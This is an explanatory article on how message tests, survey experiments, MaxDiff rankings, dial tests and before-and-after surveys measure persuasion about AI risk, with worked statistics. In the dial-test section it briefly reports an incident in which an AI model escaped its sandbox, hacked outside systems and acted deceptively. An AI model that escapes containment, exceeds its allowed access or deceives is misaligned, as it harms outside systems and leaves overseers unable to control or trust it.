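# What message tests can and cannot show about communicating AI risk

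## What is a message test, and what does it estimate?

A message test is a study that shows people different wordings, arguments or advertisements to find out which works best. Political campaigns test their advertisements before paying to air them, and advocates who want the public to take the risks of AI seriously have begun to do the same. Academic researchers run similar studies to find out how talk about AI changes opinion.

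Public argument about AI risk has two main strands. One concerns harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. The other concerns existential risk, the possibility that more capable systems escape human control and cause human extinction or something close to it. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics reply that talk of extinction distracts from harms people suffer now.

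Suppose an organisation wants governments to require safety testing of advanced AI and can afford one campaign. Its staff have drafted two texts. The first describes how AI could harm people alive today. The second describes all the future generations who would never exist if AI caused human extinction. The staff disagree about which to use, and they know too much about AI to guess well how a stranger would react to either one, so they run a test.

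Some firms have people rank messages or rate them with a dial as they watch. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested AI risk themes on 1,063 respondents and ranked jobs and children highest and existential risk lowest. But an organisation needs a survey experiment to learn whether a text changes what people think.

### From recruitment to comparison

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to see different messages, then ask everyone the same questions. This avoids relying on people to say which message changed their minds. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on politics, warns that people's own accounts of how information affects their views may be neither accurate nor truthful.

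The organisation first recruits respondents, usually through a company that pays people to take surveys online. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used one such company, Prolific, to recruit 10,800 participants across three experiments, and balanced their samples for ideology and gender. They asked how reading headlines about existential risk, immediate risks or AI's benefits affects people's opinions, which is close to the organisation's own question.

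Next, software assigns each respondent to a group at random. If people chose their own text, those who picked the one about extinction would probably be more worried about AI already, and their answers would reflect that worry as well as the text. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party, and even traits nobody measured. Any remaining differences are due to chance, and researchers can estimate statistically how large those are likely to be.

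This protection lasts only while the groups stay intact. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people a packet about language models that used anthropomorphic terms, which attribute human traits to a machine, and gave another 200 a version without them. They then dropped everyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which removed 25 people from the first group and 38 from the second. That difference could be due to chance. But if one version was harder to follow, the readers left in that group would be the more careful ones, and part of any difference in answers would come from who remained rather than from the wording.

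One group, the control group, sees neither of the organisation's texts, so its answers show what people would have said anyway. Hoes and Gilardi showed their control group no headlines. Other researchers use a placebo, an unrelated or neutral text, so that every group spends a few minutes reading. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, assigned some participants to read warnings about advanced technology and others to read a magazine article that discusses blocking malicious uses of AI but not existential risk. The choice of control matters because an effect is always relative to what the control group saw. If the control group reads nothing, some of the effect may come from merely having thought about AI for five minutes. Giving the control group an article about AI removes most of that difference between the groups.

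Finally, respondents answer questions, in most of these studies immediately after reading a message once. Researchers call this a single-exposure design. Hoes and Gilardi, for instance, had people rate how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing the described issue".

### The treatment effect

The comparison itself is a subtraction. The treatment effect of a message is the average answer among people assigned to it, minus the average answer in the control group:

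$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{message}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose the organisation recruits 3,000 people and assigns 1,000 to each of its two texts and 1,000 to a placebo about gardening. It then asks them whether the government should require safety tests before a company releases an advanced AI system. In the placebo group, 50 percent say yes, compared with 56 percent of those who read the present-harm text and 53 percent of those who read the long-future text. The estimated effects are therefore 6 and 3 percentage points.

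Another 3,000 people would have given slightly different figures. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one such sample to the next. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m} + \frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c}}$$

where $p_m$ and $p_c$ are the shares saying yes in the message and control groups, and $n_m$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of people in them. For the present-harm text this gives

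$$\sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{1000} + \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval stretches 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 1.6 to 10.4 points. If the organisation repeated the whole exercise many times and worked out an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect.

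The interval for the long-future text runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points, so it includes zero. The staff can't conclude from this that only the present-harm text works. They wanted to know how the two texts differ from each other, and that difference is 3 points, with an interval that also runs from −1.4 to 7.4. The present-harm text may therefore be a good deal better than the long-future text, or slightly worse. Narrowing the interval would take more respondents.

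The 6 points are also a net figure. The text could have won over 6 people in every 100 and put off none, or won over 16 and put off 10. Nobody can observe the effect on a single person, because no one can both read and not read the text before answering.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, included a message test in a survey of 2,000 US adults that it published in 2019. Every respondent read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The control group read only that, while the other three groups each read an extra passage that argued for staying ahead of China, warned that the race could lead to war, or stressed the danger to humanity as a whole. In the control group, 256 of 510 people (50.2 percent) then agreed that the US should invest more in military AI, compared with 229 of 493 (46.5 percent) in the group that read the war warning. These raw counts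 give an effect of −3.7 points, with a standard error of 3.2 and a 95 percent interval from about −9.9 to 2.4. Among people who read the case for staying ahead, 47.9 percent agreed, which was also lower than in the control group. A gap of about two points could easily be due to chance in groups this small, though the passage may have backfired. Because the control group also read about an arms race, these figures measure only the effect of adding each extra passage.

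### Percentage points and standard deviations

Percentage points suit yes-or-no questions. A rise from 50 to 56 percent is 6 percentage points, though it can also accurately be reported as a 12 percent increase, because 6 is 12 percent of 50.

Results on rating scales are harder to interpret. In the first experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average would rise by that much if 28 in every 100 respondents moved up one point and the rest didn't change their ratings. In the third experiment, the rise was 0.25 on a 1-to-5 scale and 0.31 on a 1-to-10 scale. The 0.31 rise is smaller relative to its scale, covering about 3 percent of the distance from one end to the other, compared with 6 percent for the 0.25 rise. It was also no longer statistically significant after Hoes and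 Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

Researchers compare results across scales by dividing the effect by the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how widely the answers vary. When a yes-or-no question splits people evenly, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so the invented 6-point effect is 0.12 standard deviations. If answers on a 1-to-5 scale had a standard deviation of 1.2, an effect of the same size would be a rise of about 0.14.

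Neither unit measures how worried people were to begin with. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, respondents thought existential harm from AI less likely than immediate harm, even in the control group. That is a baseline level, what a group thinks before it sees any message. Existential headlines still changed opinion about existential risk, and they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which counts against the critics' worry about distraction. An organisation that dropped its long-future text because few people worry about extinction would be mistaking a baseline level for a treatment effect.

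### Same facts or different considerations

The organisation's two texts differ in their framing, because each makes a different consideration about AI stand out. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of framing. Equivalence framing states the same fact in logically equivalent ways, as when a journalist reports either that two-thirds of voters favour a policy or that one-third oppose it. Emphasis framing highlights different aspects of an issue, as when a politician talking about homeless families stresses either a child's right to safe housing or the cost of emergency shelters.

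Messages about AI risk are almost always emphasis frames. A text about people alive today and a text about unborn generations make different claims, and a reader may accept one and reject the other. Brugman reports that about nine in ten frames in experiments on political communication are emphasis frames. An equivalence frame for AI risk would still be easy to write. In one well-known survey, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction from human-level AI at 5 percent, and a campaigner could instead speak of a 95 percent chance of avoiding them. Even then, Brugman notes, the choice of wording can hint at what the speaker thinks.

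Some communication scholars argue that their field should stop studying emphasis frames, because when two texts contain different information, researchers cannot attribute a difference in answers to framing alone. Others reply that politicians and journalists rarely confine themselves to equivalent wordings, so tests of emphasis frames come closer to real debate. Such a test seems good enough for an organisation that has to print one of two texts, because it needs to know how each performs as a whole. The objection matters when staff want to know why one text did better and apply the lesson to the next one they write.

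Hou and colleagues' study comes close to comparing the two kinds directly. Their main packets kept the substance of each article and changed only whether the wording made AI sound human. This made little or no detectable difference across thirteen outcomes. Another packet, called "Doomsday", had different content and warned of catastrophic harm. After reading it, people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but their views on who is responsible for harms and on AI replacing workers barely changed. This suggests that content matters more than wording, but the comparison is uneven. Only 97 people read the Doomsday packet, and Hou and colleagues measured its effect against the same readers' earlier answers, with no control group. The questions about safety testing also changed between rounds, which may account for some of the drop in confidence.

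### What the estimate holds for

Random assignment makes the 6 points in the invented test a fair estimate of a quite narrow effect. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* describes the wider problem as whether a causal relationship "holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes".

The estimate applies to the particular text tested. Another writer with the same brief would have chosen other examples and another tone. Hoes and Gilardi tried to keep style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*, but they too tested particular headlines. A result for one text about present harms may therefore not hold for other messages about present harms. It may also not hold for other readers, since paid respondents have agreed to look at whatever comes up on the screen, unlike a voter scrolling through a phone. The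 respondents' answers don't show how supporters of different parties, officials or technical experts would react.

A message test's result also depends on its timing. The political scientist Munger points out in *Knowledge Decays* that such an experiment estimates an effect for a particular time, place and population. GovAI's respondents read about an AI arms race more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. EGAP adds that people who have already seen a message outside the survey may show no effect from seeing it again. As news coverage of AI grows, more of any control group will have already heard the arguments.

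Saying yes to a question about safety tests takes almost no effort, and the organisation presumably hopes for more, such as a signature, a donation or a call to a legislator. It would need separate evidence to know whether the people who changed their answers would do any of these things. The respondents also answered within minutes of reading, and nobody asked them again later, so the organisation doesn't know what they would say after a month.

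## Which tests of AI risk messages measure persuasion?

Much of the published advice on how to talk about AI risk comes from studies without a randomised control group. The researchers had people rank messages, turn a dial while listening to a script, answer the same question before and after a talk, or say whether a text had changed their minds. These methods are quick and cheap, and a campaign can learn something about its audience from each. Persuasion is harder to measure because it means that people think or act differently from how they would have without the message.

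### Ranking messages with MaxDiff

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three co-authors prepared 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested the messages on people across the United States using MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling). Each respondent saw four randomly drawn messages and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times with a new draw each time.

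The simplest way to turn the picks into a score is to count them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{picks as most compelling} - \text{picks as least compelling}}{\text{appearances}}$$

With 1,063 respondents and 15 rounds of four messages, each message appears about 3,500 times. If people pick a message as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 500 times, it scores 0.2. A score of zero means that people picked the message as most and least compelling equally often, either because they are lukewarm about it or because it divides them. In the mental health theme, one message described an AI therapist that was good "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". That message lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero.

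Trippenbach and his co-authors had sensible reasons for choosing MaxDiff. On an ordinary rating scale, many people rate everything highly and some are more generous than others, so it is hard to tell the messages apart. With MaxDiff, people have to choose between messages, which is easier than ranking 18 of them. The researchers also argue that it resembles real decisions, where people have to set priorities.

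Existential risk ranked lowest of the six themes overall. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The paper concludes that existential risk is not an effective theme and that the two top-ranked themes, jobs and children, have the most potential to mobilise the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on the paper to argue that the AI safety field leads with its least mobilising message.

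But a MaxDiff score only compares a message with the others on the list. Every round produces one winner and one loser, so the 18 scores add up to roughly zero whatever respondents think. One message would come top even if none of them changed anyone's mind. The test also has no control group. The software randomises which messages compete in each round, but over 15 rounds a respondent has about a 98 percent chance of seeing any given message at least once.

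The ranking may also reflect how worried people already were about each risk. Someone who already worries about losing their job will probably find a message about jobs compelling, and may hold the same opinion after reading it. A message about extinction could rank low and still change opinions, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did.

The ranking is even weaker evidence of how people would act, because respondents were predicting their own behaviour. In focus groups, Trippenbach and his co-authors found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to jobs as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This gives some reason to doubt the claim that jobs are the best theme for mobilising people.

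Persuasion researchers disagree about how well people's judgments of a message's effectiveness predict its real effects. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people judged a message to be and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error, and concluded that such judgments are useful when planning a campaign. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) objects that correlations across individuals cannot show whether the message people rate higher works better. People who find a text convincing may well agree with it more than its other readers do, perhaps because they agreed with it from the start. This pattern could hold for each of two texts even if readers rated the first higher and the second changed more minds.

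A randomised trial in Britain offers a partial check on the American MaxDiff ranking. Social Change Lab's charity-funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned message experiments with eight groups each. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the resulting trial measured 3,467 adults' willingness to act after they had read about different AI harms. Environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, jobs 58 and human extinction 14. Extinction came last in both studies, which lends some support to the bottom of the MaxDiff ranking. Jobs did much worse than in the American study, but the two studies covered different countries and lists of harms, so the gap may have little to do with method.

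An organisation with 18 drafts could reasonably use MaxDiff to choose three or four for a survey experiment. It would risk discarding a draft that people dislike but learn from, so it might want to include one low-ranking draft in the experiment.

### Dial tests

In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they watch or listen, so researchers can see how they react to each sentence. Campaign firms use these tests to edit advertisements. Narrative Strategies' *Bridging the Ideological Divide* describes a test the firm ran on a rough-cut advertisement about American manufacturing to find out what appealed both to supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement and to other voters.

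Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) applies the method to AI risk. The firm ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July 2026, and again in August. In the July script, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, to make catastrophic risk seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

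Between the rounds, the full extent of an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, became public. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked outside systems, and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the three executives' warnings with this story. Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

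This may be right, since a real event is a better reason to believe in a danger than a warning from someone who sells the product. But several other things changed between July and August. The new script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. The August participants were either new people, who may have been more worried about AI to begin with, or the same people hearing the case for a second time.

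The news also changed between the rounds. Engagious notes that most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident before their session, so coverage of it probably explains little of the shift, but they may have seen other stories about AI in those weeks. Engagious observed only the combined effect of the changes in script, participants and news. Its summary also gives no dial scores or group sizes, so readers cannot tell how large a "sizable" shift is.

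Engagious could have separated these causes by testing both scripts in August and randomly assigning each group to hear one of them. News would then have affected both sets of groups alike. The test would have needed many groups, because people in a room influence one another. One participant who brings up *Terminator* can change how everyone else hears the next sentence, so ten people in one group provide much less information than ten people tested separately.

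Dial groups are much better for finding out why a line fails. Participants rejected the claim that AI makes people dumber because those who used it did not think it was making them dumber. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" but were more open to specific measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A liberal woman asked who would regulate the regulators. An organisation could learn this before paying for a large survey, and a survey with fixed answers might have missed it.

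The July groups also supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This finding is useful to a campaign for regulation, but it is not evidence that the script persuaded anyone, because participants may already have held these views.

### Asking an audience before and after

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the same people the same questions before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote arguing that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

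About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven probability bands. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 percent.

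That figure makes the shift look larger than it was. The median is the middle person's answer, and it could move only by a whole band, so a few people moving up a band could raise it by 20 points. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 did not change their answer.

If people had been equally likely to move either way, a 29 to 6 split would almost never occur, so chance is a poor explanation. Outside news is also a poor explanation, because the two surveys were only about an hour apart. The result is therefore stronger evidence of change than a comparison of focus groups held weeks apart.

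Social pressure is harder to exclude. As Kestin and Soares acknowledge, people who have just heard an hour of discussion about extinction may feel they ought to give a higher number, even anonymously. The 40 people who answered only the first survey may also have been less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second. The organisers could have offered seats by lottery and sent both surveys to the people who missed out, using them as a control group to estimate how much answers rise without the talk. This would not have removed the pressure on those in the room.

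A lottery would not have solved self-selection either, because the attendees all wanted to spend an evening on the subject. Before the event, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of US voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. Their median risk estimate was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in a survey by the research group AI Impacts. Even if the event did change the attendees' views, their response may be a poor guide to how a less interested audience would respond.

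Their prior agreement also limited how much change the scale could measure. On the priority question, 73 percent chose "strongly agree" before the talk, so about 65 of the 89 people had no higher answer to give. This is called a ceiling effect. Afterwards 85 percent strongly agreed, an increase of about 11 people out of the 24 who could have moved up. The 12-point rise could understate the effect of the same event on an audience that started out undecided.

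Kestin and Soares also compared attendees by how much they had already heard or read about the topic. One person who had heard nothing is left out here.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average shift in risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
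| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The paper concludes that such events change newcomers' views most, which is plausible because experts have usually met the arguments before. The groups also began with similar risk estimates, so the difference probably isn't due to experts having less room to raise theirs. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, when people surprised by the talk may have decided they had known little beforehand. The fall in experts' risk estimates comes from just two people.

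### Asking people whether they changed their minds

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports a pilot study in which 100 people in the United States each read one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk: a summary of expert concern, an explanation of how AI systems can pursue goals too literally, an analogy about an eight-year-old hiring someone to run a huge company, or a story in which humans gradually lose control. Wilson asked whether the reading had affected their concern. The whole survey took an average of three minutes, and 79 percent said they were more concerned, 19 percent reported no change and 2 percent said they were less concerned. Wilson calls it a "definitive finding" that short texts can influence concern.

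The answer options favoured this result. Respondents could say they were slightly, moderately or much more concerned, but had only one option for less concerned. If people had clicked at random, 60 percent would have reported an increase. Twenty of the 100 respondents were Wilson's friends and family, and he thanks them for listening to him talk about AI risk for months.

Balanced options would have helped, but people are bad at reporting how information changes their own minds. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) compared such reports with the results of randomised experiments. In one test they described Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. 87 percent of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57 percent of Republicans said it made no difference.

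In a randomised experiment with other respondents, the accusation cut support among Republicans by 2 points on a seven-point scale, while average support among Democrats differed by only 0.02 points. The self-reports had suggested that Democrats were more affected. Democrats presumably had little support for Cornish to withdraw, and used the self-report question to express disapproval.

People who are asked how much their opinion has changed often report what their opinion is instead, which Graham and Coppock call response substitution. When respondents could first state their level of support, fewer said it had changed. Self-reported change pointed in the wrong direction in 12 of 20 comparisons with experiments, about as often as would be expected by chance. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* repeats this count among its corrections to the article.

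The same thing could easily happen with AI risk. A reader who has worried about AI for years may choose "much more concerned" because it is the closest option to "very concerned". Wilson's 79 percent therefore includes both people the text alarmed and people who were already alarmed, in unknown proportions.

Walker and co-authors found a similar problem when they surveyed the same voters before and after a New York jury convicted Donald Trump in 2024. The verdict had almost no effect on his supporters' voting intentions, yet answers to a question about whether it had changed their minds suggested that it had increased his support. Kestin and Soares avoided this problem at Harvard by asking for people's current estimate both times.

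Graham and Coppock recommend a counterfactual format when researchers cannot run an experiment or survey people beforehand. Respondents give their opinion, then say what it would have been if they had not known the information. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes a survey company's experiment on concern about COVID. When asked directly, 39 percent of respondents said they had become more concerned, compared with 17 percent under the counterfactual format. People still guess wrongly about what they would have thought, but in the Cornish test their guesses correctly showed a larger loss of support among Republicans than among Democrats.

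Wilson's study contains one randomised comparison, between four texts randomly assigned to readers. On a scale from −1 to 3, the loss-of-control story scored highest for concern, at 1.88, and the text about literal goals scored lowest, at 1.24. With about 25 readers per text, the differences among the four were not statistically significant. Wilson nonetheless reports an effect size, Cohen's *f*, of 0.228 and takes it to mean that the texts had a moderate effect on concern. But Cohen's *f* measures how far apart the groups' averages are, relative to the variation within each group, so it would be zero even if all four texts had greatly raised concern by the same amount.

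Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 respondents from Prolific, so adding a control group of 100 who read an unrelated text would have cost less than $160. Wilson could then have estimated each text's treatment effect by asking everyone how concerned they were now, without mentioning change.

The table sets out what a result from each design can support.

| Design | What people do | Claim it supports | What remains unknown |
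|---|---|---|---|
| MaxDiff | Pick the most and least compelling messages from small sets | People find one message more compelling than another on the list | Whether either message changes opinions or behaviour |
| Dial test in a focus group | Turn a dial as they listen, then talk | These listeners liked one line and objected to another | Whether the script changed their views, and how common those views are |
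| Two rounds of groups with a revised script | React to a different script at a later date | The second round went better | Whether the script, the participants or the news made the difference |
| Before-and-after survey | Answer the same question twice | These people gave different answers afterwards | How much of the change came from the arguments, and whether other audiences would respond |
| Self-reported change | Say whether a message changed their mind | People say that it changed their mind | Whether it did, and in which direction |
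| Random assignment among messages, with no control group | Read one message and report their current opinion | One message produced higher answers than another | Whether either did better than no message |
| Survey experiment with a control group | Report their current opinion after a message, a placebo or nothing | The message changed these respondents' average answer by an estimated amount | Whether the change lasts, leads to action or occurs outside the survey |

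## How much do results depend on the questions and the respondents?

Researchers can use a control group to tell whether a message changed people's answers. The size of that change, and sometimes its direction, also depends on what the researchers ask, how people enter their answers, and who takes the survey.

### The AI Impacts poll

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest. Respondents first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful analysis or error checking, so its figures are more useful for suggesting what can go wrong with such questions than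 for estimating public opinion.

In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. The people who lowered it often said they found the argument fairly compelling. Each text in that round listed counterarguments under the argument. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from the second and fourth rounds, and estimates then rose overall.

A split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur by chance only about once in 80 tries, so the fall was probably real. The counterarguments are the most likely cause, but the evidence comes from comparing separate rounds, not randomly assigned groups. Campaign messages usually meet opposition too, so testing an argument on its own may overstate its effect.

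In the main round, without counterarguments, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent gave the same answer twice. With 500 respondents, that means roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 15. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

Some of this movement was noise. People answered by typing a number, moving a slider or clicking a button for a range such as 5 to 25 percent. Those with sliders changed their answers most, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice unless you remember it. Someone who went from 30 to 33 percent may not have changed their mind. Such slips tend to cancel out in an average, but they make it less precise and inflate any count of people who "moved". AI Impacts was surprised that people using buttons changed their answers about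 as often as people typing, since buttons should have hidden small changes.

The format also affected the estimates people gave before reading anything. Across all formats, the average was 24 percent and the median 11 percent. Estimates were substantially lower with buttons, perhaps because two of the buttons, for less than 1 percent and for 1 to 5 percent, made low answers seem more acceptable. Researchers can still compare randomised groups if every group answers in the same format, but they can't reliably compare two polls that used different formats.

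One of the eleven texts was a control, which the poll introduced, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It ranked third most compelling, but third from the bottom at raising estimates of the chance of catastrophe. People may have found it compelling because its claim is easy to believe, or because they were not reading closely. One respondent rated a text 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. The exact rankings mean little, because each text had only about 45 readers and all eleven had average ratings between 2 and 3 out of 5. But the result adds to doubts about whether a message's ratings predict its effect.

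The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. It gave 5 percent as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, and a reader suggested in a comment under the post that people adjusted towards that number. Someone who starts at 24 percent has a reason to lower their estimate after learning that experts say 5. The same person might also take the issue more seriously and support regulation more strongly because experts have endorsed it, but a question about probability would record only the lower estimate.

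### Several outcomes from the same headlines

Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments were much larger, and the researchers preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data. The results still varied with the question. The first experiment, in February 2024, asked 3,000 Americans about AI's capability to cause various harms. Hoes and Gilardi then realised this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood and impact separately, and in June they asked 4,800 Americans about capability, likelihood and impact.

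The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk on views of AI's immediate harms. The P value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05.

| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Effect | P | P after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
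| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had changed nothing, chance alone would still produce P values below 0.05 in three or four of the 69 tests, on average. The chance of at least one false positive would be 97 percent if the tests were independent. They were not, since the same people answered several questions, but the problem is similar. The correction raises each P value according to how many tests the researchers ran.

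In the second experiment, the headlines seemed to make people think immediate harms were more likely but less serious. A researcher who had asked only about impact could have reported that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, while one who had asked only about likelihood could have reported the opposite. Neither result held after the correction or reappeared in the third experiment.

The two estimates for impact differ by 0.53 points. Judging by their P values, that is at least two and a half standard errors, so chance may not be the only cause. Half of the second sample was British. People in that experiment also rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while those in the third rated all of them. But this is the widest gap in the table, and the widest of several gaps will often look surprising even when chance alone produced it.

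The most robust result was the rise in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm. On the 1-to-5 scale, it remained statistically significant after correction in both experiments that asked about it. It is also the outcome closest to what the headlines were about. People can agree that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting one. A later section covers whether the headlines led anyone to sign a petition.

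An organisation comparing two texts on ten questions has the same problem on a smaller scale. Jost (2026) argues in *The Price of Convenience* that cheap online panels have made the problem worse, because researchers can afford to test more relationships and then report only the significant ones. The organisation can protect itself by choosing one main question before the survey starts and treating any differences on the other nine as results to check in another test.

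### Guessing what the researchers want

People who read a page about human extinction and are then asked how dangerous AI is can probably guess the purpose of the study. If they give the answer they think the researchers want, the result is a demand effect. A control group cannot remove this effect because only the people who read the message get that hint about the study's purpose.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this by repeating five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. They told randomly chosen respondents what the researchers expected to find. In some versions, they told one group that the researchers expected a rise and another that they expected a fall. They compared the treatment effect among people who were told this with the effect among people who were not. If respondents had wanted to help the researchers,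 the effect should have shifted in the direction they had read about, but on average it did not.

They next offered a bonus of 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the bonus increased one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, even the bonus made no detectable difference.

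Mummolo and Peterson also estimated how much demand could inflate results in a bad case. People who had guessed the purpose of one experiment showed an effect 6 points larger in the next, a difference that could easily be chance. If it were real and entirely due to demand, it would raise an average effect of 18 points to about 21. They conclude that this matters only for studies of very small effects, which tests of AI risk messages may well be. An extra 3 points would double the invented 3-point effect of the long-future text, and the average rise in the AI Impacts poll was only 1.3 points. Demand is less of a problem when choosing between two texts, because it would distort the choice only if it favoured one of them.

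*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a blog post about an argument by the researcher Gaurav Sood, offers a less comforting explanation for the missing demand effects. Respondents may not have helped the researchers because they had not read what the researchers wanted. Mummolo and Peterson found some support for this, as many of their respondents could not pick the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it. But people who skim the instructions probably skim the message too, so a sample that avoids demand effects this way will understate the message's effect on attentive readers.

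De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the wider evidence and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects. An organisation that is still worried could follow Mummolo and Peterson and tell a random part of its sample that it expects the text to make people less concerned. If the text has the same effect on this group as on the rest, the effect probably doesn't come from respondents giving the answers they think the researchers want.

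### Asking before and after

A survey experiment is more precise if it includes a pretest, a question about people's opinions before they read anything. People differ widely in how much they worry about AI, and those differences are the main source of noise when researchers compare two groups. With a pretest, researchers can compare people who gave the same answer at the start. Unlike in the before-and-after survey at Harvard, they also question a control group both times, so they can still see what would have happened without the message.

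Researchers have often avoided pretests, which ask the outcome question before the treatment as well as after it, for fear that people would stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found in six studies that asking twice tended to give the same results as asking only afterward, with much greater precision. In a larger replication, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six experiments on each of three samples, with 13,163 people in total. Asking twice shrank effects by 20 percent on average (95 percent interval about 12 to 29 percent), but it also cut the standard error roughly in half.

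Whether that is a good trade depends on the size of the sample. The typical error of an estimate combines its bias with its noise:

$$\text{typical error} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + SE^2}$$

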